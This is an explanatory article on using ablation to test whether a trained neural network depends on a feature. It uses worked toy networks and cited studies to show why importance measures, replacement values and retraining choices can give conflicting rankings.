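# Testing by ablation whether a trained neural network depends on a feature, and why importance claims vary with the measure

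## What an ablation test asks, and why importance measures can disagree

In an ablation test, an experimenter removes one feature from a trained neural network, or replaces its value with something uninformative, keeps the rest of the network fixed, and measures how much worse the network does its task. The term "ablation" comes from neuroscience, where researchers damage a small region of a brain and watch which abilities suffer. People ablate networks to find parts they can delete to save computation, to learn whether a medical classifier relies on the tumour or on a hospital's stamp in the corner of the scan, or to check whether the few features in a published explanation account for the network's behaviour.

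Instead of ablating features, a researcher can rank them with less computation by how active they are, how much they vary, how large the weights attached to them are, or how steeply the output changes with them. People call all of these measures "importance", but the measures can rank the same features differently.

### The parts of a network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures the network's error on examples. The network computes in layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, usually applies a nonlinear function (a common one, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero), and passes the result on. A unit's output for a given input is its activation. In a convolutional network, a design long used for images, a small pattern of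 weights called a filter slides across the image. The filter's outputs form a feature map, and "unit" then means the whole map.

In this field, "feature" can mean a property of the input, such as stripes, or the part of the network's activity that carries that property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, describes units that respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Because a unit can carry more than one property, researchers also work with directions. A direction is a weighted combination of units, such as 0.6 times one unit plus 0.8 times another, that they treat as a single axis in the space of activations.

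Two common methods for choosing directions are principal component analysis and sparse autoencoders. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to the first along which they vary most, and so on. The share of the total variation that each of these principal components accounts for is called its variance explained. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct the first network's activations from a few active items in a large learned dictionary. Each item, called a latent, has its own direction and activation. Both methods aim to describe the activations well and don't take the task into account when choosing directions.

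### Present, useful, used, needed

Suppose a network sorts photographs of animals, and the feature in question is grass in the background. Someone could make four different claims about the grass, and they are easy to confuse.

Grass is *present* in the activations if someone can tell from them whether the photograph shows grass. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property from the activations. Presence doesn't show that the network uses the property because, as Barez and colleagues point out, activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) documents this mismatch between presence and use in vision transformers that count objects. These networks cut an image into patches and keep a list of activations for each patch. In the final layer, probes could read the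 count from the patches that held objects, but those activations had no causal effect on the answer. The activations in the middle layers did affect the answer, although probes could read the count from them only weakly.

The researchers behind *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) met something similar when they split activations into the latents of a sparse autoencoder. They ranked the same latents by how much weight a probe gave them and by how steeply the model's margin between "True" and "False" changed with them. Many of the latents that mattered to the probe appeared to be readouts and not drivers of the answer. (Steepness is itself only an estimate of what an intervention would do, so this is softer evidence than an ablation.)

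Grass is *useful* in the data if knowing about it helps to predict the label. This is a fact about the photographs, in which cows tend to stand in fields, and doesn't depend on any network. A trained network may not use every useful feature. According to *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025), the network may underfit and overlook a feature, or leave it unused because it duplicates others.

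A network can also respond to a useless feature. In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) altered a diabetes dataset so that age no longer correlated with the diagnosis, then trained a predictor on it. SHAP and LIME, two popular methods that score inputs by altering them and recording changes in the output, still gave age some importance. Rawal and colleagues count this as a mistake, which it is if the goal is to learn about diabetes. But the scores may be correct as a description of what the predictor responds to, although they could also reflect its odd behaviour on the unrealistic patients that such methods create.

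This network *uses* grass if changing only the activity that carries information about grass changes its answer. It *needs* grass if it cannot maintain its performance without that information. A network may use grass without needing it if the outline of the cow is enough to maintain its performance.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows how easily a test of one piece of a network's activity can be mistaken for a test of whether the network needs a feature. Suppose a layer holds the same yes-or-no quantity *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*). A probe reads the first copy, so the experimenter deletes that copy and leaves (0, *y*). If later layers also read the first copy, accuracy collapses, even though the layer still contains *y*. If they read the second copy, accuracy doesn't change, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the network doesn't need *y*.

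Similar problems occur in real networks. Jiang deleted the probe's direction in small networks trained on formal tasks such as tracking bracket depth, then fitted a new probe to what remained. The new probe recovered the old accuracy, with 1.000 before and after in one transformer, and 0.987 before and 0.988 after in a network of another design. In two pretrained models, Jiang instead removed directions until no linear probe could beat chance, then deleted all of them from the running model. The models lost 0.71 and 0.89 of their relative accuracy, but less than 0.03 when the same number of random directions was deleted. So the models did need the information, at least in the form a linear probe can read.

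### Measuring dependence without an answer key

Nobody has a list of right answers to check importance claims against. People choose the data, architecture and loss, but training then produces a procedure that no one wrote down. Cai and colleagues call this a paradox because judging an explanation requires knowing exactly how the model behaves, and people want explanations because they lack that knowledge.

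Labels on the data don't show which features a trained model uses. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the features that give rise to the label from those that influence a particular model's prediction, which may include spurious ones. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), which discusses heat maps for image classifiers, points out that a person's outline of a bird in a photograph can't serve as the answer key, because the classifier may also rely on the background. According to *XAI-Units* (2025), synthetic data provide a trustworthy answer key only for a handcrafted model, because ordinary training yields imperfect models that need not follow the rule behind the data.

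What researchers can do is intervene. The definition of importance that goes with an ablation test is

importance of a feature = loss after ablation − loss before ablation,

with both losses measured on the same test examples and every weight left alone. A large positive number means that the network depends heavily on the feature. Zero means that this removal did no harm, which could be because the network ignores the feature or because something else covered for it. A negative number means that the network did better without it.

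Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use nearly the same subtraction to build an answer key. They can remove a component cleanly from synthetic data, and they define its true importance as the model's output before removal minus its output after. This is somewhat circular, since a method scores well against this key by agreeing with ablation. Removal is less clean with natural data, because something has to replace the feature, and a strange replacement can itself disrupt the model's output.

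The sign of an importance score varies between papers. Barez and colleagues use a performance score, where higher is better, so they subtract the score after ablation from the score before it, and a positive result means that the model relies on the feature. In *FORTE* (2026), a framework for retiring features from commercial recommender systems, a negative score marks a feature that the model relies on.

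Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) give a simple example of the test in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*. They trained a small network, with 20 units in its first hidden layer, on images of handwritten digits, and it classified 94.6% of test images correctly. They then silenced one unit at a time by setting its incoming weights to zero. Silencing the most important unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while silencing another lowered it by 1.4. Silencing a third lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points, so a feature can help with most of a task and hurt performance on the rest.

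Meyes and colleagues also retrained damaged networks. In VGG-19, a large image classifier, they removed a quarter of the filters from either of the two layers where damage reduced performance most. After one more pass through the training data, the network included the right label in its top five guesses almost as often as before the damage, within one point of its original score. The undamaged VGG-19 had depended on those filters, but the task did not require them, because neighbouring weights could compensate after further training.

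An ablation with frozen weights measures how much the existing network depends on a feature, while one with retraining measures how useful the feature would be to a new network, given everything else in the data. Some fields reserve the word "ablation" for the retrained version. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) does so on the grounds that a retrained model never has to handle inputs unlike those it learned from, and that one training run per feature is practical with about ten features. In *FORTE*, engineers first disturb features in the frozen production model to find candidates for removal, and only then retrain without them.

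### A network with two features

Since a trustworthy key calls for a handcrafted model, here is a very small one. Two independent inputs, x1 and x2, each take the value +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the target is x1 + x2. The network stores them in two units,

h1 = 10·x1 and h2 = x2,

and outputs 0.1·h1 + h2. That equals x1 + x2 every time, so the squared error is 0. By construction, the two inputs matter equally to the task and to the network.

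If we ablate h1 by setting it to its average, 0, the output becomes x2. This misses the target by x1, and the squared error is 1. Ablating h2 instead leaves an error of x2, and the squared error is again 1. The other measures are as follows.

| Measure | h1 | h2 | What it tells the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of activation | 10 | 1 | How large the stored numbers are |
| Share of variance | 99% | 1% | How much of the variation in activations lies here |
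| Incoming weight | 10 | 1 | How strongly the input drives the unit |
| Outgoing weight | 0.1 | 1 | How much the next step magnifies the unit |
| Gradient of the output | 0.1 | 1 | How far the output moves per small change in the unit |
| Added error from noise of standard deviation 1 | 0.01 | 1 | How much a disturbance of fixed size hurts |
| Gradient times activation, average size | 1 | 1 | Roughly how far the output would move if the unit went to 0 |
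| Added error from ablation | 1 | 1 | How much this network depends on the unit |

Variance scales with the square of a feature's size, so h1 has variance 100 and h2 has variance 1, which gives h1 100 out of 101, or 99%, of the total. A principal component analysis would return h1 as the first component, and someone who plotted only that component could report that it captures 99% of what the layer does. But removing h2, which has the other 1% of the variance, would remove half the network's signal.

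Every row is correct. An engineer who plans to run the network on hardware that adds noise of a fixed size to every unit should use the noise row and protect h2. The same noise in h1 adds only a hundredth as much squared error, because h1's outgoing weight shrinks the noise tenfold before it reaches the output. If the noise were instead proportional to each unit's own spread, with standard deviation 10 in h1 and 1 in h2, it would add an error of 1 in either unit.

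The disagreement comes from scale. Replacing the 10 in h1 with any other nonzero number *c*, and the 0.1 with 1/*c*, leaves the network's output the same for every input. Ablation still gives 1 and 1, but the variance share of h1 is 99% when *c* is 10, 50% when *c* is 1, and 1% when *c* is 0.1. A measure that changes while the function stays the same cannot by itself show how much the function depends on the feature. Barez and colleagues explain that a sparse autoencoder could likewise shrink the activations of its latents and lengthen their directions to compensate, without changing its reconstruction, and that designers typically fix the length of each direction to prevent this.

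Ordinary training might not leave such unequal weights in place, because many training recipes penalise the sum of the squared weights. For h1, that sum is 100.01 with the weights 10 and 0.1 but only 2 with the weights 1 and 1. Controlled experiments on variance are needed to test whether large imbalances survive in networks that learn their own features.

The table uses the gradient of the output. The gradient of the *loss* would be 0 for both units, because the network already fits the target perfectly and a tiny change in either direction barely raises the loss. A researcher who ranked units by that gradient would conclude that neither one mattered.

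### Gradients and activations in an image classifier

Gradient times activation matched ablation in the example because the network was linear. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) explains that the two can differ when the network is nonlinear. Suppose the output equals a unit's activation but is capped at 1, and the activation is 2. A small change in the activation doesn't change the output, so the gradient and the product are both 0. Setting the activation to 0, however, lowers the output from 1 to 0. The product can also be larger than the effect of ablation. If the output is instead the amount by which the activation exceeds 1, or 0 if it doesn't, then an activation of 1.1 gives a gradient of 1 and a product of 1.1, but ablating the unit lowers the output by only 0.1.

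Their remedy, which they call conductance, starts from a blank baseline input, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the real one. Along the way it adds up the part of the change in the output that flows through the unit. In formula, with *F* for the output, *u* for the unit's activation and *x′* for the baseline,

conductance of *u* = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂u) · (∂u/∂xᵢ) dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input, and the gradients are those at the point α has reached. The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline. For the capped output above, conductance gives 1, because the path passes through the region where the unit still had an effect. In the two-feature network, with a baseline of zeros, it gives each unit a score of size 1.

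Dhamdhere and colleagues compared these measures with ablation on GoogLeNet, a network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. For each of 100 images, they took the ten filters that a measure ranked highest, removed them one at a time, and recorded the drop in the predicted label's score. The measure's correlation with that drop was 0.92 for gradient times activation, 0.79 for conductance and 0.07 for activation alone, so at least among the most active filters, a filter's activation barely predicted the effect of removing it.

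It is less clear which of the top two measures is better. Dhamdhere and colleagues warn that removing filters one by one is very close to computing a gradient in one large step, so the ablation test favours gradient times activation. The order changed when they picked a few filters by each measure and trained new classifiers on those alone, to see how well the filters distinguished categories. With five filters, conductance led with an average accuracy of 69% over four tasks, against 57% for gradient times activation and 47% for activation. This second test shows how useful the chosen filters are for classification, and a measure can do well on it without being the best guide to which filters the original network depends on.

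Measures that take little compute sometimes correlate with ablation results. In the digit networks of Meyes and colleagues, removing a unit tended to reduce accuracy more if the unit's incoming weights had moved further from their random starting values. The pattern held in nearly all of 20 further networks. But it was found in one small architecture, and the two-feature network shows why we can't assume it holds elsewhere.

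### Learned gates in an EEG study

A more tempting shortcut is to have the network learn the importance scores itself. Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues tested this on simulated brain recordings in *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG* (October 2026). They generated the signals from a mathematical model of interacting groups of neurons, then trained networks to infer four parameters of the model, such as connection strength, from seven summary features of the signal. The features included total signal power and dominant frequency, and the networks received the value of each feature at five electrodes.

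The gate was a small additional network, trained together with everything else, that multiplied each feature by a weight between 0 and 1. One version set the seven weights independently (sigmoid), and the other made them add up to a fixed total (softmax). Deshmukh and colleagues calculated each feature's importance score by multiplying the size of the standardised feature by its gate weight and averaging over the data. They compared this score with the drop in R² when the feature was missing. R² measures how closely the estimated parameters follow the true ones, and 1 is perfect. The numbers below are averages over nine training runs with different random seeds, with ranks in brackets.

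| Feature | Drop in R² without it | Sigmoid gate score | Softmax gate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total signal power | 0.210 (1) | 0.343 (7) | 0.094 (6) |
| Kurtosis | 0.042 (2) | 0.349 (6) | 0.087 (7) |
| Skewness | 0.041 (3) | 0.451 (4) | 0.123 (5) |
| Hjorth complexity | 0.041 (4) | 0.471 (3) | 0.124 (4) |
| Hjorth mobility | 0.031 (5) | 0.595 (1) | 0.126 (2) |
| Dominant frequency | 0.012 (6) | 0.594 (2) | 0.132 (1) |
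| Spectral slope | 0.002 (7) | 0.443 (5) | 0.124 (3) |

The feature whose absence hurt performance most by far ranked last or second to last in the gate rankings. The rank correlation between the two orderings, computed within each seed and then averaged, was −0.61 for the sigmoid gate and −0.56 for the softmax gate, where +1 means identical orders and −1 means a complete reversal. It was negative in all nine seeds. When the gate rankings used the gate weights alone, without the size of the features, the correlations weakened to −0.30 and −0.21. Poor performance does not explain the result, since mean R² was 0.791 without a gate, 0.792 with the sigmoid gate and 0.761 with the softmax gate.

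Scale is again a likely explanation. If a gate multiplies a feature by 0.3, the next layer can multiply it by 3.3 and restore it to roughly its original size. Deshmukh and colleagues cite this kind of rescaling as a known reason to distrust such weights. They do not claim to have established what the gates reflected.

Their ablation, however, retrained the whole network from scratch without each feature. The drops show how much worse a new network performs when it must learn from the other six features, but they do not directly measure what any one gated network depends on. This distinction matters little for total signal power. Networks trained without it reached an R² of only about 0.58, while the sigmoid-gated networks reached 0.79, so the gated networks must have used signal power even though it ranked last. The small drops are harder to interpret. Dominant frequency and Hjorth mobility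 both describe how fast the signal oscillates, so a new network that lacks one can probably learn to use the other instead. A gated network trained with both might still depend heavily on dominant frequency, in which case its high gate score would be right. Settling this would require the other kind of ablation, which means freezing the gated network's weights, replacing the feature with its average, and measuring how far R² falls.

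## Choosing what to remove and what to put in its place

Before running an ablation, the experimenter chooses what to remove and what value to replace it with. Either choice can change the result enough to reverse an importance ranking. If performance barely changes (a null result), what that means also depends on the kind of object removed, because each kind leaves the network different ways to keep the information.

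### Inputs, units and directions

The easiest thing to remove is part of the input, such as a column in a table or a patch of pixels. If removing a column has no measurable effect, the trained network can do without that column while it has all the others, which may include a near-duplicate.

Removing a unit removes all the information it carries. If fifty units each carry a little information about some property, removing any one of them may have no visible effect on performance. That null result shows only that the other units were enough on these test examples. A large effect is also ambiguous, because one unit can carry information about several properties, and the rise in loss doesn't show which of them the network depended on.

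To remove a direction, the experimenter takes the layer's activations *h* and a direction *v*, scaled to length 1, and computes

h′ = h − (v·h)v.

The formula h′ = h − (v·h)v removes the part of *h* that lies along the unit vector *v*. With v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), v·h is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so h′ = (2, 1) − 2·(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The edited activation has the value 0 along *v* for every input, and its components at right angles to *v* are unchanged. Adding (v·μ)v to h′, where μ is the average activation, sets the value along *v* to its average instead of 0.

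If removing a direction has no effect, this means only that the network didn't need what was encoded along that direction. The same property may also be encoded along another, as in Jiang's layer with two copies of *y*.

### Erasing a concept from every linear readout

Some researchers therefore try to remove everything about a concept that a linear probe could use. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) did this with BERT, an early language model. The experimenter erases a property, such as each word's part of speech, from the activations, passes the rest to the layer that predicts words, and measures how much the predictions worsen. The original method, called INLP, deletes one probe direction after another until no linear probe can detect the property, much as Jiang did in the pretrained models.

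*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out the full test in four steps. The experimenter checks that the activations contain the property, that removing it hurts performance, that removing the same amount of random information hurts less, and that giving the property back restores most of the performance. If giving it back doesn't help, the erasure probably damaged something else. This is a risk with INLP because it can delete many directions, and the paper's hypothesis is that newer erasure methods remove the target more precisely.

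One of these is *LEACE* (2023), which rests on the theorem that linear classifiers can learn nothing about a concept if and only if every class has the same average activation. For a yes-or-no concept, a linear probe's score is a weighted sum of activations, so if the two classes have the same average activation, they also have the same average score. The usual losses for training probes are convex, so spreading scores around their average cannot lower the expected loss. The probe therefore does no better than giving every example the same score.

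LEACE makes the class averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes the edit as

h′ = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(+1/2) (h − μ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and the plus sign marks a pseudo-inverse. Reading from the right, the formula subtracts the average, rescales the activations so that every direction in which they vary has variance 1 and none are correlated, picks out with P the part that is correlated with the concept, undoes the rescaling, and subtracts the result from *h*. A yes-or-no concept takes up at most one direction in the rescaled space. In Jiang's layer, the class averages are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so LEACE deletes the line between them and removes both copies at once.

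The guarantee covers only linear probes trained with a convex loss. Suppose that, after erasure, one group's activations along some axis are −1 and 1 and the other's are −3 and 3. Both groups average 0, but the absolute value of the activation identifies the group, and two ReLU units can compute it. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar example in two dimensions, in which a curved boundary still separates the groups after LEACE. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that even a linear score can still rank pairs from the two groups well when their averages are equal. If nine members of one group are at −1 and a tenth is at 9, while all members of the other group are at 0, both groups average 0, but the second group's member scores higher in 90% of cross-group pairs.

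A null result after LEACE means the network didn't depend on the part of the concept that a linear probe can learn. The network may still use a nonlinear trace of the concept, or a later layer may recompute the concept from other information. *LEACE* addresses the second possibility with "concept scrubbing", which erases the concept at each layer in turn.

A large drop can also be misleading, because erasing a feature removes part of whatever is correlated with it. Erasing grass from photographs of animals, for example, also removes some of the evidence for cows. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a variant, SPLINCE, that preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label, which should reduce this side effect.

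### Latents and pieces of the weights

A sparse autoencoder's latent comes with a complication, because the autoencoder never reconstructs the activations perfectly. If the experimenter deletes a latent and passes on the reconstruction, the damage includes the harm from reconstruction itself. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, avoid this by writing the activation as

x = decode(a) + e,

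where *a* holds the latents' activations and *e* is the reconstruction error on that input. They set one entry of *a* to zero and leave *e* alone. With nothing ablated, the model's output is exactly the original.

But the error term can carry information too. The autoencoders that Li and Subramani used on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, left 6% to 53% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer. So if ablating a latent has no measurable effect, the network may still be getting the same information from *e* or from other latents.

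The result of an ablation can also depend on which latents the experimenter groups together. In one of Li and Subramani's tasks, the text describes two people and a gift, and the model must name the person who receives it. Removing 256 latents that were among the most important for at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top latents cut the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats, reducing its probability by a factor of at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents encode the sentence template, while those that identify the name differ from example to example.

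A null result also applies only to the part of the network that receives the edited activations. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) studied PolarBERT, a transformer that estimates a neutrino's direction from flashes of light in a detector under the Antarctic ice. PolarBERT condenses each event into 256 numbers, which a small final network, the direction head, turns into a direction. One latent in these numbers was active on bright events with little noise. Removing it changed the average angular error by 0.034 degrees, about the same as removing unrelated latents (0.024 degrees).

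They then trained a second head on the same frozen numbers to predict how large the error would be. Removing the same latent raised this head's prediction, multiplying one plus the predicted error in degrees by about 1.36. So the latent mattered to the second head even though it was irrelevant to the first. Here the team did drop the reconstruction error, but they had checked that this turned the predicted direction by only 0.65 degrees on average, compared with 56 degrees when they replaced the whole summary with its mean.

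All of these methods edit activations, but a researcher can also remove part of the weights. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) split each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices, each the product of a column *U* and a row *V*. Each rank-one matrix takes the dot product of the incoming activations with *V* and outputs *U* scaled by the result. Removing one stops that operation, but the others can still use the activations' component along *V*.

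One method defines a piece's importance on a given input as how much of it must be kept to leave the network's output unchanged. A small network, trained alongside the pieces, predicts an importance *g* between 0 and 1 for each piece on each input. During training, the method multiplies each piece by a random number between *g* and 1 and penalises any change in the output. A second penalty pushes *g* towards 0, so a piece should keep a high score only if the network uses it on that input.

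The 2025 work tested only toy models. A successor, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), applied the idea to a language model with 67 million parameters. It split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were ever important and about 205 were in use at a typical position in the text. The new method requires that any subset of the supposedly unimportant pieces be removable, so it also searches for the combination whose removal does the most damage.

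This requirement held only in part. Weakening unimportant pieces at random raised the original model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84. When the experimenters searched for a harmful combination, the output's divergence from the original was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25.3 after 160. An importance of zero for a piece of the weights thus means that randomly ablating it along with the other unimportant pieces should do little harm on that input, though the network may still use the information that the piece reads.

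### Zero, the mean, or something else

Whatever the object, something has to go in its place. Take the earlier two-feature network, where h1 = 10·x1 and h2 = x2, and add a third unit,

h3 = 5 + 0.1·x3,

where x3 is also +1 or −1 with equal chance. The output is now 0.1·h1 + h2 + h3 − 5 and the target is x1 + x2 + 0.1·x3, so the network is still perfect. The third input matters very little, but its unit sits at a high constant level. The table gives the squared error that each replacement adds.

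| What replaces the unit's value | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 1 | 25.01 |
| The unit's mean | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Its value on another random input | 2 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Its own value plus noise of standard deviation 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| The constant that minimises the loss | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

h3 looks 25 times as important as h1 when the replacement is zero, but only a hundredth as important when it is the mean. Setting h3 to zero removes the 5 that the next step depends on, so the output is wrong by about 5 on every input, which accounts for 25 of the 25.01 error. Only the remaining 0.01 comes from losing x3. An engineer who deleted the unit and changed nothing else would get the full error of 25.01, but could avoid nearly all of it by adjusting the bias.

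Zero is a more natural replacement value for a unit or latent that is usually inactive, because later layers have often received zero from it. Li and Subramani point out, however, that there is no general reason to expect zero to be neutral.

Resampling, which takes the value from another input, costs twice as much as the mean in the table. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, state the general result for a linear model fitted by least squares. Shuffling feature *j* among the examples adds, on average,

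2·β_j² · Σᵢ (x_ij − x̄_j)²

to the total squared error, where β_j is the feature's coefficient and x̄_j its mean. The true value and the borrowed one both vary around the mean, independently of each other, and their variances add up. Mean replacement leaves only the first of the two. A constant factor of 2 doesn't change a ranking, but in a nonlinear network the factor needn't be constant.

Replacing a unit's output with its mean can disrupt a network more than resampling does. Suppose a unit outputs +1 or −1 equally often, and the next step takes the absolute value, which is always 1. The network doesn't use the sign, which is the only thing that varies, so resampling correctly shows no effect. Replacing the unit's output with its mean, 0, changes the result from 1 to 0, because 0 is a value the unit never takes.

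Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can harm a network's performance. *Deletion* removes information about the input that the network was using. *Spoofing* inserts false information, which makes the network treat the input as a different one or puts the network into a state that never occurred in training. An importance score should measure deletion. Zero, mean and resampling ablation all delete the information completely, because their replacement values don't depend on the current input. They differ only in how much they spoof. Adding noise does not fully delete the information, because the noisy value still depends on the original.

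Their proposal is to use the constant that gives the lowest average loss:

a* = argmin over a of E[ L(model with the component set to a, original model) ].

The loss here compares the ablated model's output with the original model's output, not with the correct labels. No replacement that ignores the input can do better than a*, the constant with the lowest average loss. A random replacement's loss is an average of the constants' losses, and an average cannot be lower than the lowest number in it. Any loss above that of a* must therefore come from spoofing.

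In practice, the experimenter starts from the mean and improves the constant by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for research on the internals of language models, allows up to 1,000 steps for each component and stops early if the loss on validation data has not improved for 150 steps.

Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2-small, using the same kind of gift-giving sentences. They ablated attention heads (parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text) and MLP blocks (layers of ordinary units that process each position separately). For the median component, the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as the mean and 17.7% as much as resampling. So for a typical component, most of the damage measured by the older methods came from spoofing.

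They also compared each method with a more careful replacement, which takes the value from the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation with that method was 0.907 for the optimal constant, 0.825 for the mean, 0.828 for resampling and 0.590 for zero. The optimal constant had the highest correlation, but like the mean, it can miss a component that the network needs. If every test sentence is in French and a component signals "this is French", a constant can supply that signal just as well as the component did. The component's measured importance would then be zero, even though the network would fail without the signal. Measured importance therefore depends on which inputs the experimenter tests on and averages over.

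Li and Subramani tested circuits, small sets of components that are supposed to account for a behaviour, in five language models on six tasks. They first set the components to zero, then repeated the tests using the mean activation at each position in the text. Their conclusions about how consistent and task-specific circuits are did not change. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy drops under the two replacements had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, and 0.86 or 0.80 for circuits made of single neurons, depending on how they had selected the neurons.

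The choice of replacement did change individual values. For one way of selecting neurons, the circuits' measured necessity was lower under mean ablation than under zero ablation, falling from 0.48 to 0.39 in one Llama model and from 0.49 to 0.36 in the other.

This is reassuring for studies that remove whole groups of components and compare the drops in accuracy. It is less reassuring for rankings of single components, where Li and Janson found only moderate agreement between replacing with zero and using the careful replacement. A high correlation across whole circuits could also hide a few units like h3.

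### Inputs that the network never met

Replacement causes the same trouble in the input, where people have studied it for longer. In permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, the experimenter shuffles one column of the data and leaves the others in place:

importance of feature j = Σᵢ [ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with column j shuffled)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ].

*Randomized Ablation Feature Importance* (Merrick, 2019) defines a feature's importance as the expected rise in loss when a random draw from the feature's own distribution replaces its value. The estimate of this rise is an average over many replacements, so it has a standard error, and Merrick recommends reporting a confidence interval. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate covers the true value about 95% of the time.

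The interval accounts for sampling variation but not for unrealistic inputs. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that uses both pregnancy and gender. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The training data contained no pregnant men, so the measured importance depends on how the model happens to extrapolate to them.

They showed the effect in a simulation with ten features, each between 0 and 1, and a known linear rule. Features 1 to 5 had a coefficient of 1, feature 6 had no effect, and features 7 to 10 had coefficients of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They trained random forests (averages of many decision trees) and small neural networks on 2,000 examples at a time. When the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly. When features 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance for both kinds of model ranked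 them above features 3 to 5, which had the same coefficient, and often above feature 9, which had a larger one. The ranking stayed correct for linear models, because a linear model extrapolates correctly when the true rule is linear.

The scores partly reflect how these models behave on inputs unlike any real example, which is irrelevant to someone who wants to know what a model depends on in use. One could still defend the scores as a correct account of how the models respond to shuffled data.

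One remedy is to shuffle only in ways that keep the inputs realistic. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) proposes three such methods and reports that they identify the important variables far better than unrestricted shuffling does.

But restricting the shuffle also changes what the score measures. Suppose two columns are identical and the network reads only the first. Any realistic replacement for a value in the first column must match the second, so it equals the original value and the measured importance is zero. Unrestricted shuffling would show that the network relies entirely on the first column. When features are strongly correlated, the experimenter has to choose between unrealistic inputs and a score that leaves out information the other features also carry.

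Some unrealistic inputs are easy to avoid. Networks often receive a category, such as a person's occupation, as a row of zeros with a single 1. Changing those entries separately can create a person with two occupations or none. Hameed, Sharpe and colleagues (2022), in *BASED-XAI*, recommend replacing the whole category with another valid one, which made their ablation results less noisy.

### Retraining after the removal

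Retraining without the feature, as in the EEG study, also avoids abnormal inputs, but it takes more computation. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test which methods for scoring pixels find the ones that matter. They called the test ROAR, for "remove and retrain".

ROAR tests 18 methods of ranking an image's pixels by importance, using three image datasets. For each method, it replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, in both the training and the test images. It then trains a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from scratch on the altered images, five times for each setting. If a method has found the informative pixels, the new networks should do badly.

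Their control removed pixels at random. The ordinary network classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet test images correctly, but without retraining, its accuracy fell to 0.5% when 90% of the pixels were removed. Networks trained on images with 90% of the pixels removed reached 63.53% on such images. Most of the ordinary network's drop in accuracy therefore can't be due to lost information. The network had never seen images with so many grey gaps and had not learned to classify such images.

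In this test, several popular scoring methods did no better than choosing pixels at random. The only tested methods that did better were VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad, two of the methods that combine many noisy estimates.

But, as with the retrained EEG networks, the 63.53% measures how well new networks do with the remaining data, not what the original network used. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. If it doesn't, the removed pixels may have been uninformative, or the remaining pixels may carry the same information.

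Their own demonstration on artificial data shows how far frozen and retrained models can diverge. They generated 16 features, of which only the first 4 carried a signal *z*, and all 16 shared a strong common noise η:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10.

Here *a* is zero except in its first 4 entries, *d* spreads the common noise over all 16 features, and ε is a small amount of independent noise. The task was to predict whether *z* was positive. Hooker and colleagues removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. The performance of a frozen least-squares model fell quickly, while retrained models performed well until the informative features began to be removed. They count this in favour of retraining because it shows that the ranking was bad.

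The frozen model deteriorated because it did depend on the 12 uninformative features, even though they carry no signal of their own. They contain the same noise η as the informative features, so a least-squares model gives them weight to subtract the noise and uncover the signal. Removing them leaves the noise uncancelled. A retrained model learns to cancel it by comparing the 4 informative features with one another, so retraining doesn't reveal that the original model depended on the other 12.

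### Controls

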